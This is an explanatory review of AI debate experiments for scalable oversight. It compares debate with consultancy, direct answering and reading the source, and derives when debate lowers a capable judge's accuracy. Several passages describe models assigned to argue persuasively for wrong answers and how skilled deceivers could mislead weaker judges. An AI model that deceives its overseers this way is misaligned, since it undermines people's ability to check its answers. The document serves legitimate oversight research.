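# Baselines in AI debate experiments, and when debate makes a capable judge less accurate

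## What is an AI debate, and what can it be compared with?

An AI debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge is a person or a model, usually one weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Most experiments since then have tested only the judging, not the training. Researchers stage debates on questions whose answers they already know and count how often the judge picks the right one. To tell whether debate helps, they have to compare the result with the judge's accuracy under some other arrangement, and the choice of that arrangement can reverse the conclusion.

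### The problem of supervision

Developers train language models partly on judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to score well on the predictions. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot do this, training produces a model whose answers merely sound true. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only wastes a good example.

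Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can reliably supervise systems that become more capable than they are. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which a supervisor who does not understand the science can neither improve nor check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds mathematical proofs, software engineering and medical diagnosis as work that people can no longer simply check for correctness.

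Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can perform some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In harder tasks still, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also contain a mistake the person cannot see, so the criticism would itself need criticising, and so on. This leads to debate, in which two systems keep answering each other until the person knows enough to decide.

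### The 2018 proposal

The game in its original form has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

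One suggested instruction for the judge is along the lines of "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are used mainly in training. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

Debate depends on a premise that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An agent that lies faces an equally skilled opponent whose reward depends on exposing the lie. If exposing a lie is easier than telling one, honesty is the better strategy and training should push both agents towards it. Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved the premise for human judges, and they say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

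"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge has formed an opinion, since the judge might have felt sure after two of these statements and been wrong.

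The example also shows why a debate can be short. The full case for a destination is a branching tree of points, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and if both sides choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole. Counting primes gives an exact example. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below some huge number *x*, and how many are below *x*/2. If the total is false, her count for the lower or upper half must also be false. Bob names a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob again names a false one, and they repeat this until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a billion numbers needs about thirty halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number, yet will catch a false total if Bob plays well.

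Irving and colleagues draw an analogy between debate and complexity theory, which classes problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to computations that stay feasible as the problem grows) can check a single agent's answer to any problem in NP. With two agents playing optimally over polynomially many turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. The analogy assumes optimal play and a judge who decides the last small step correctly, and neither assumption is safe with real models and people.

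### One debate from start to finish

Most experiments assign the debaters their answers, whereas the 2018 game lets them choose. The experimenters provide one right answer and one wrong one, and tell each debater which to defend. In such an assigned debate, one side always has to argue for a falsehood.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example of a debate. The question asks who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what role she plays in its first two chapters. Both answers describe her as the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie. According to answer A, she goes with Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy a lunch. According to answer B, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes during a hike. Answer A is correct. The judge is a person who has not read the story.

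Two copies of one model each receive the story, the question and an answer to defend. Their instructions are almost identical and don't indicate which answer is correct. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because models trained to be honest then tend to give up, and because any difference in how the two debaters argue might reveal the correct answer to the judge.

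*Speeches.* In each round, both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. Each has a private space for planning and a 150-word limit for the speech itself. In this experiment, each debater also drafted sixteen versions of every speech, and another model selected the one most likely to persuade. In the opening speeches, Debater A quotes the lines in which the children search all morning and then eat their sandwiches, and Debater B quotes Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive.

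In round two, the debaters attack each other's case. A objects that Eddie gives his explanation at dinner, well after the hike. B replies that the hike "doubles as an educational journey". In round three, each side defends its own case. A repeats that B has confused the order of events, and B argues that Teena is learning throughout the story.

The judge reads the transcript of the three rounds in order and then chooses an answer. This judge picked A with 85% confidence, writing that the talk about isotopes seemed to have taken place over dinner.

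Debate formats vary between experiments. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's statement from the same round before replying, which may be an advantage. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, who wrote their openings simultaneously and then alternated. The judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop. Each judge scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the deduction, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1 and one who is certain and right scores 0. Another round is worth requesting only if the judge expects it to raise log₂ *p* by more than 0.05.

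### Hidden sources and shared information

The question about Teena is a hidden-source task, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, so the judge has to rely on what they say and quote. Experimenters use such tasks to create and control a knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge, even when all three are the same model.

In a shared-information task, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so any advantage the debaters have must come from knowing more or reasoning better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes logic puzzles of this kind. One puzzle gives a list of premises, including that Fae is a cat, and asks whether it is true or false that Fae is not herbivorous. The two options are chains of reasoning that a patient judge could work through without help. One is correct, and in the other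 the experimenters have replaced statements with their negations.

Researchers disagree about which kind of task provides better evidence about future supervision. Khan and colleagues prefer tasks that hide the source text from the judge, because a judge who shares all the information can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. Jiang and colleagues think hiding a text is a poor way to simulate a judge's lack of ability, because a judge can often spot a contradiction in an argument about a story it hasn't read, while even a well-informed judge may believe a falsehood too sophisticated for it to follow. Kenton and colleagues similarly expect the long-run gap between people and AI to include reasoning and creativity as well as facts.

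The two kinds of task are also less distinct in practice than in their definitions. One question in Kenton and colleagues' hidden-source set is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Only the debaters have an encyclopedia article to consult, but a judge who knows some anatomy doesn't need it.

### QuALITY and the quotation check

The story about Teena and Eddie comes from QuALITY, a reading test used in many debate experiments. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *QuALITY: Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!* Its texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read a whole text and wrote questions with four answer options each, and they earned a bonus for questions that were clear but hard. One group of readers then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five seconds to answer, while a second group had no time limit.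 The HARD subset is the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers also picked the most tempting wrong option, called the "best distractor".

A debate needs only two answers, so Khan et al. and Michael et al. both kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, which gives the debater defending it a plausible case to argue. Both teams also used only science-fiction stories, where general knowledge does little to help a judge, and only questions that every reader who was not rushed had answered correctly.

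Because the judge cannot read the story, a debater could invent evidence. Irving and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that agents may reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read, but that debate works only "if this revealed context cannot be a lie." The later experiments meet this condition with a simple program. When a debater marks words as a quotation, the program removes punctuation and capital letters, searches the story for exactly those words, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, length limits let the debaters reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

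The check only establishes that certain words occur in the story. It can confirm that Eddie explained isotopes, but not that he did so on the hike. The opponent still has to point out that a genuine quotation comes from the wrong scene, or that a speaker has left out the line that matters. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising far more capable systems would have such a tool.

### The comparisons

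**Direct answering** means the judge answers the question without help from another model or access to any hidden source. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, and a *capable judge* is one who already scores well above chance when answering directly. Experimenters usually measure direct-answering accuracy in a separate run. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead asks each judge for an answer before and after the debate, to see who changed sides and in which direction. Without a measurement of this kind, a high score after a debate might reflect only what the judge already knew.

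**Answering with the source** means the judge receives the whole text and answers from it. This comparison exists only for hidden-source tasks, and it indicates roughly how well the judge could do with direct access to the evidence.

In **consultancy**, one model argues to the judge for a single answer, with no opponent. In the standard form that answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually ask the consultant questions. Michael and colleagues devised it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person must evaluate an expert who may be misleading them. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate. Later variants change how the consultant gets its answer or add a second consultant.

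Khan and colleagues recommend consultancy as the baseline when the source is hidden from the judge, and the judge's unaided performance when the debaters' only advantage is that they are stronger models.

**Answer-only judging** gives the judge a question and one proposed answer, with no argument from an adviser or critic, and asks whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues use it alongside a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution and a critic, free to agree or disagree, comments on it. On a programming problem, an answer-only judge reads a proposed program and decides whether it would pass the tests, whereas in direct answering the judge has to write a program that passes them. A judge may be able to find a bug in a program it could not have written.

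## How can the same results show that debate helps and that it harms?

Suppose a judge is right 86% of the time after reading debates, 67.5% of the time after consultancies, and 90% of the time with no help. Debate is 18.5 points better than consultancy but 4 points worse than leaving the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

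### What each difference measures

The difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy estimates the value of an opponent, who both argues for the other answer and criticises the case already made. To separate these effects, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer and neither adviser sees the other's case. The difference in accuracy between debate and double consultancy then estimates how much the criticism contributes.

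Subtracting the judge's accuracy when answering directly from its accuracy after a debate estimates how much the judge gains or loses overall by listening to the debaters. A supervisor deciding whether to stage debates at all needs this number, since the supervisor could always ignore the models and answer alone.

On hidden-source tasks, the judge's score with the source gives a rough ceiling. Khan and colleagues combine it with the other two scores in a measure they call the performance gap recovered:

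share of gap recovered = (debate − direct) / (with source − direct)

If a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the source and 74% after debate, debate has recovered 24 of a possible 40 points, or 60%. This share is negative when the judge does worse after debate than alone. It is also unstable when the judge's scores alone and with the source are close. If a judge scores 86% alone and 90% with the source, a debate score of 88% gives a share of 50%, and a score of 84% gives −50%.

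The ceiling is often an estimate. Michael and colleagues estimated theirs at 92.5%. Khan and colleagues measured one for their model judges, but for their human judges they instead used a figure of 89% from QuALITY's own readers, which they expect is too low for their filtered set of questions.

### The break-even point

Debate can turn a judge's wrong answers into right ones and its right answers into wrong ones. Let *Q* be the judge's accuracy when it answers directly, without a debate. The correction rate *r* is the share of its wrong direct answers that become right after the debate, and the harm rate *h* is the share of its right direct answers that become wrong.

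Alone, the judge gets a fraction 1 − *Q* of the questions wrong, and debate corrects a fraction *r* of those, for a gain of (1 − *Q*)*r*. It gets a fraction *Q* right, and debate spoils a fraction *h* of those, for a loss of *Qh*. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *Q*)*r* − *Qh*

The change is zero when *r* = *Q*(*r* + *h*), which gives a break-even point of

*Q* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

Debate helps the judge below this accuracy and harms the judge above it. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same equation for any extra step that revises a model's answer. The equation follows from counting answers and assumes nothing about how judges think, so it holds exactly for any set of questions on which the answers before and after the step are known.

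Take debates that correct half of a judge's errors and spoil a tenth of its right answers, so that *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1. Out of 100 questions:

| Right alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 80 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 |

The break-even point is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The debates are equally good in every row, five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The judge at 90% still loses accuracy because, out of every 100 questions, it has only 10 wrong answers that debate could fix and 90 right answers that debate could spoil.

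To break even, *r* must be *Q*/(1 − *Q*) times as large as *h*, and this multiple rises steeply as *Q* approaches 100%. Reitich points out that it is 3 for a baseline of 75% and 19 for a baseline of 95%. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, a judge at 95% cannot gain from any procedure that turns more than one in nineteen of its right answers into wrong ones.

With these rates, debate moves every judge's accuracy 60% of the way towards 83%, whether it starts above or below that. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive an equivalent formula for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. In their experiments, models that started at different accuracies ended up at the same level, as the formula predicts.

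### Real rates vary with the question

The table holds *r* and *h* fixed as the judge improves, but with real judges both would probably change. A strong judge's remaining errors may be on questions that are also too hard for the debaters, which would lower *r*. The judge may also have better reasons for its correct answers and abandon them less often, which would lower *h*. The table therefore does not show whether a particular strong judge will lose accuracy.

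Reitich shows how much the rates can vary in an experiment simpler than debate. One model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's, it corrected 263 of its 327 errors and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. At these rates, the break-even starting accuracies are about 59% and 93%. Starting accuracy therefore explains only part of the contrast, because Llama's solutions were also much more helpful than Mistral's.

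The difficulty of the problems also matters. Reitich sorted arithmetic problems by how many layers of operations they contained and used rates from one sample to predict Mistral's accuracy on another. When both samples had the same mix of problems, predictions from a single average pair of rates were off by about 0.8 points, no worse than those from separate rates for each level. When the second sample contained problems of only one level, predictions from the average pair were off by 7.1 points and those from the separate rates by 3.8. An average *r* and *h* from one set of debates could likewise give inaccurate predictions for a harder or easier set.

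### Why standard consultancy is easy to beat

Because the adviser in standard consultancy is wrong half the time, the score is the mean of two accuracies:

consultancy score = ½ (accuracy with a right adviser + accuracy with a wrong adviser)

A judge that always agrees with the adviser is right when the adviser is right and wrong when the adviser is wrong, so it averages 50% across the two cases, no matter how much the judge knows. A judge that completely ignores the adviser gets the same score as when it answers directly.

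Now suppose the judge who scores 90% alone scores 95% with a right adviser and 40% with a wrong one. The right adviser adds 5 points and the wrong one removes 50, so the consultancy score, the average of the two cases, is 67.5%. Debate lowered this judge's accuracy from 90% to 86%, but it still beats consultancy by 18.5 points because consultancy lowered accuracy more.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In their view, strong evidence for debate would be a judge scoring clearly higher with debate than with direct answering, or even as high as with access to the source.

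The result also depends on how often the experimenters have the adviser argue for the wrong answer. If the adviser in the example were right 84% of the time and the judge responded to it the same way, the consultancy score would be about 86%, level with debate. If the adviser were right 91% of the time, the score would match the 90% the judge gets alone. Comparing debate with standard consultancy can still show that an opponent protects a judge from a misleading adviser, which is what the designers of the comparison wanted to test, but it cannot show that the judge needed an adviser.

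### How strong should the direct-answering baseline be?

Direct answering covers several procedures, and comparing debate with a weak one makes debate look better than it is. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge sees the question and two options and answers without any worked examples. Khan and colleagues recommend a baseline for stronger debaters in which the unaided judge either sees worked examples or writes out its reasoning before answering.

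In a side experiment on ten benchmarks, Khan and colleagues compared debate with a stronger baseline, using the same model as debaters and judge. The baseline on each benchmark was the best of four methods: answering at once, answering after five examples, reasoning in writing, and planning before solving. Debate beat it on only one benchmark. Picking the best of four scores after the fact favours the baseline a little, because some of the best method's lead will be luck.

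Such aids can matter as much as the debate itself. Khan and colleagues had a GPT-4-Turbo judge read debates about QuALITY stories. Taking the majority of several votes raised its accuracy by 4 points, and showing it a few examples raised it by about 6. Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain from six examples, and found that written reasoning either made no clear difference or made their judges worse. They suspect that a weak judge who reasons for itself pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. A researcher therefore has to try these aids both with and without a debate. If the judge gets several votes after a debate but only one when answering alone, the difference between the scores includes the effect of voting.

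Unequal computation raises a similar problem. In Khan and colleagues' three-round debates, the two debaters wrote sixteen drafts of each speech, or 96 drafts per debate, while a judge answering directly may need only one call to a model. An equal-compute baseline would spend the same computation on the judge, for instance by having it answer many times and taking the majority answer. Suppose a judge scores 80% alone and debates with the rates in the table raise that to 82%. If repeated voting would have raised it to 84%, debate was the worse use of the computation. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a problem to improve their answers. On reasoning tasks, this did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

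Using equal amounts of computation is not always the right standard, though. If the judge is a person, their time is the scarce resource, and the computation used for the debaters' drafts may matter much less. Voting also does little for a judge who lacks the necessary text, since guessing more often won't teach someone what happened in a story they haven't read.

On tasks without answer options, such as writing a program, direct answering tests a different skill from judging. Elasky and colleagues report that one of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of a set of abstract puzzles whose answer is a whole grid of cells. A coin toss would judge a proposed grid correctly half the time. Subtracting 12.5% from the judge's accuracy after debate would therefore count the difference between solving and checking as a benefit of debate. Elasky and colleagues instead use direct answering to measure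 how hard the task is, and compare debate with judging the proposed answer without a critic.

### Separate runs, or the same judge before and after

A separate direct-answering run gives *Q* and the net change, but researchers cannot calculate *r* and *h* from the two totals alone. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic word problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made seventeen right answers wrong. To find out, researchers have to compare the two sets of answers question by question.

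Asking the same judge before and after the debate provides that match, and it also accounts for groups that start from different levels. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The debate group finished 10.1 points ahead, but it had started 1.8 points ahead. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started 10 points behind, so the final gap of about 9 points understates a difference of nearly 19 points in how much the two groups changed.

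In that experiment, Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic, which left many errors to correct. Judges who started at 41.3% and then guessed at random would average 50%, so roughly half of the 16-point rise could have happened without the judges learning anything from the debates.

Models also change their answers when a question is simply repeated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked models the same questions twice with no new information. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers but changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. These rates are close to those in the worked example, even though there was no debate. A before-and-after experiment therefore needs a comparison group that answers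 twice with nothing to read in between to show that debate caused a change. Even then, giving a first answer may make a judge less likely to switch to a different one. Collecting the direct answers in a separate run avoids this problem.

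## How does debate compare with letting the judge read the source?

When a question is about a story, the simplest alternative to a debate is to let the judge read the story. Two early experiments with human judges came close to making this comparison by letting the judges look at the text for a short time. Later experiments did not give judges the text, and debate looked much more useful in them.

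### Judges who could search the text

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories. For each question, the writers produced a case for the right answer and a case for a tempting wrong one. Each case had up to 500 characters of argument and one to three short quotations, or snippets. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they argued for, five times as large if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

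The judges, 194 crowdworkers, could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the whole story and 30 more to choose an answer. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sets of snippets, and the story with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. Neither writer responded to the other, so the third condition resembles double consultancy with the source added.

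The wrong option in each question had either fooled most hurried readers in the original QuALITY tests, or struck most careful readers as the best distractor, or both. Judges' accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| The wrong option had | Story | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met both tests | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Only fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
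| Only struck careful readers as the best distractor | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

In every row, the snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. They explained this mainly by the independence of the two cases, which meant that nobody pointed out the flaws in the misleading one. Mistrust may also have contributed, since 21 of 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. The time limit seems a less likely cause, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the median judge who saw arguments finished in 57 seconds.

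The same team then had new writers supply the missing rebuttal to each existing case, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that only bounty hunters would insist on undamaged captives. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters want to study the humans.

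This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They always had the story and the snippets. In one condition they also read the opening arguments, gave an answer, read the rebuttals and answered again. They could abstain, and at first the payments made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure.

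Without arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to between 20% and 21%. When the experimenters changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were 75% sure, judges were wrong between 13% and 14% of the time with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

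Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and each type averaged more than 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation. Parrish and colleagues suspect that the questions are the cause. Some questions have one answer that is plainly false, and the honest writer can point to the line that refutes it. Others ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer can make a good case for either answer.

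In both experiments, the baseline judge could look things up. Such a judge benefits from snippets that show where to look, and can then read the passage without commentary. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. The results show that short written debates add little for someone who already has the text, at least on this kind of question. They don't settle how much a debate helps someone who doesn't have it.

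### Human and AI debaters with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues therefore hid the whole story from the judge. They also let the judge extend the debate, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns debating and judging. In other sessions, GPT-4 acted as the debaters or the consultant, with a human judge.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
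|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds. With GPT-4, the experiment detected no difference, but the samples were small. AI debate scored 2 points below AI consultancy, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way if the sessions are treated as independent, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The comparisons were also not perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting human debates in February 2023, devised consultancy in June and added the AI debaters in July, and the participants changed over those months.

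No run tested judges answering directly, but judges did give probabilities before reading any arguments. In 91% of the debates, these were between 45% and 55%. Judges evidently thought they were guessing, so 50% is a reasonable estimate of what they would have scored alone. Accuracy in all four settings was far above that.

The ceiling of 92.5% comes from a survey of the debaters, who had read the stories. After each debate, they rated how correct the official answer was. They rated it wholly ambiguous about 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong about 3% of the time. Michael and colleagues gave each ambiguous answer a 50% chance of being correct. With 50% as the floor and 92.5% as the ceiling, human debate recovered 34 of 42.5 points, or 80% of the gap, and human consultancy recovered 56%.

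Surprisingly, judges in AI consultancy were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer, by contrast, deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was a poor liar. Once a judge caught it in a falsehood or drew out good evidence for the other side, the judge could be fairly sure that it was defending the wrong answer. Judges had no comparable signal that a consultant was honest, so some doubt remained. The 80% average for AI consultancy therefore partly reflects how badly one 2023 model argued for wrong answers, and a more skilful liar would lower it.

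Judges were also sometimes overconfident, which accuracy doesn't measure. Under the scoring rule in this experiment, a judge who stated 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges in the other three settings averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than that baseline even though they usually picked the right answer. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their scores by only about 0.2. Much of the remaining loss came from judges who were very sure of a wrong answer, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

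### Stronger AI debaters

Khan and colleagues found a much larger benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, and the judge was either another copy of GPT-4-Turbo or a person who had not read the story. On the main test set, 21 people made 953 judgements of debates and consultancies covering 47 questions.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the story | Gap recovered by debate |
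|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) | 97% |

The result for models held up on a larger set of 400 questions, where debate recovered about 60% of the gap. The human result was also fairly stable. Across trials with different questions, prompts and debaters from the GPT-4 family, people who read finished debates scored between 86% and 92%. People did equally well whether they only read the transcript or also questioned the debaters between rounds.

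It is not clear why people did so much better with Khan and colleagues' debaters than the 78% they scored with GPT-4 debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The debaters in that earlier experiment quoted little and often repeated themselves, and 35% of the material they quoted had already appeared in the debate. Extra drafting may have helped Khan and colleagues' debaters, but people still scored at least 86% after reading debates from an early trial in the same project, which used GPT-4 without extra drafting. The prompts, the judges or the choice of questions must therefore explain part of the difference.

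Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of drafting and revision, and gave each a chess-style rating based on how often it persuaded the judge. The ratings used no information about which answers were correct. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other, the judge was more accurate with highly rated debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate after debates between two weaker models than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

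Given this trend, there is no reason to treat the 2024 scores of 76% and 88% as limits on what debate can achieve. GPT-4-Turbo was the best debater and the best judge in the experiment, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

### Why the human ceiling is uncertain

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge. It recovered different shares of the gap, 63% and 97%, only because the gaps differ in size, and the size of the gap for people is largely a guess.

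QuALITY's own readers scored 89% on a different task from the one Khan and colleagues gave their judges. The readers chose among four answers instead of two, and their score covers the whole HARD subset, not just the filtered questions used in the experiment. Both differences suggest that readers would score above 89% on the experiment's questions. New readers might still score below 100%, even though the original readers answered all the filtered questions correctly, because some of the original readers may have been lucky.

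The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If the ceiling for people were 92.5%, as it was for the model judge, debate would have recovered 86% of the gap. The share would be 80% with a ceiling of 95%, and 70% with a ceiling of 100%. In one of the earlier batches of debates, human accuracy was 92%, so debate would have recovered 110% of the gap if 89% were the most that readers could achieve.

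The floor is also uncertain, because the 60% for people answering alone comes from a later run with 24 other questions. The later run needed different questions because people couldn't answer a question afresh once they had seen it. If the true floor on the main questions were 50%, debate would have recovered 84% of the gap to a 95% ceiling instead of 80%. An error in the floor therefore affects the result less than an error in the ceiling. People who read a 900-word debate answered most questions correctly about a story they had never seen, but the data don't show that reading the debate was as good as reading the story.

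### When reading the source is a real alternative

The comparison is clearer for the model judge. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story and 76% with the debate. Reading the story also took far less compute. The judge could read a story, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, in one pass, while each debate took 96 drafts. Giving GPT-4-Turbo the text was therefore the better way to get answers to these questions from it. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debates about an article did no better than letting the judge read it.

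People may accept the debate's lower accuracy to save time. At a typical 240 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes to read and a 900-word transcript takes about four. Whether the time saved is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People can also read the debate and then check the disputed passages in the source. The 2022 experiments allowed roughly this, though the debates were very short and people had little time. The arguments gave no benefit beyond that of the snippets.

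Other sources are too long for any judge to read, such as all the published research on a disease or all the records of a large company. A judge may also lack permission to see a confidential document. In these cases, the judge cannot answer with the source, so the with-source score from an experiment serves only as a ceiling. Debate needs to beat the remaining procedures, including direct answering, consultancy, and a summary or search by a single model.

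Extending results from short stories to such cases requires some caution. Michael and colleagues ran human debates in which the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and this was usually enough. They see this as a promising sign for larger bodies of knowledge, but warn that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern that emerges only from many examples, may not reduce to a few quotations.

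Reading the source may not set an upper limit on the judge's accuracy if the judge can't understand it. Someone with no training in mathematics may be unable to tell whether a proof is correct even after reading all of it. A debate that directs this reader to one faulty step could lead to a better judgement than reading the proof would. Experiments on QuALITY can't test this, because any attentive reader can follow its stories.

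### Hidden sources since 2024

Later researchers have used hidden sources mainly to study other questions. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used QuALITY with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They started with 35 written debating strategies in seven styles, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, discarded the worse half of the strategies in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In one style, deliberately inept persuasion, they kept the worst strategies instead, as a check on the method. They ran two versions of this procedure, selecting either strategies that won debates or pairs of strategies that together led the judge to the right answer.

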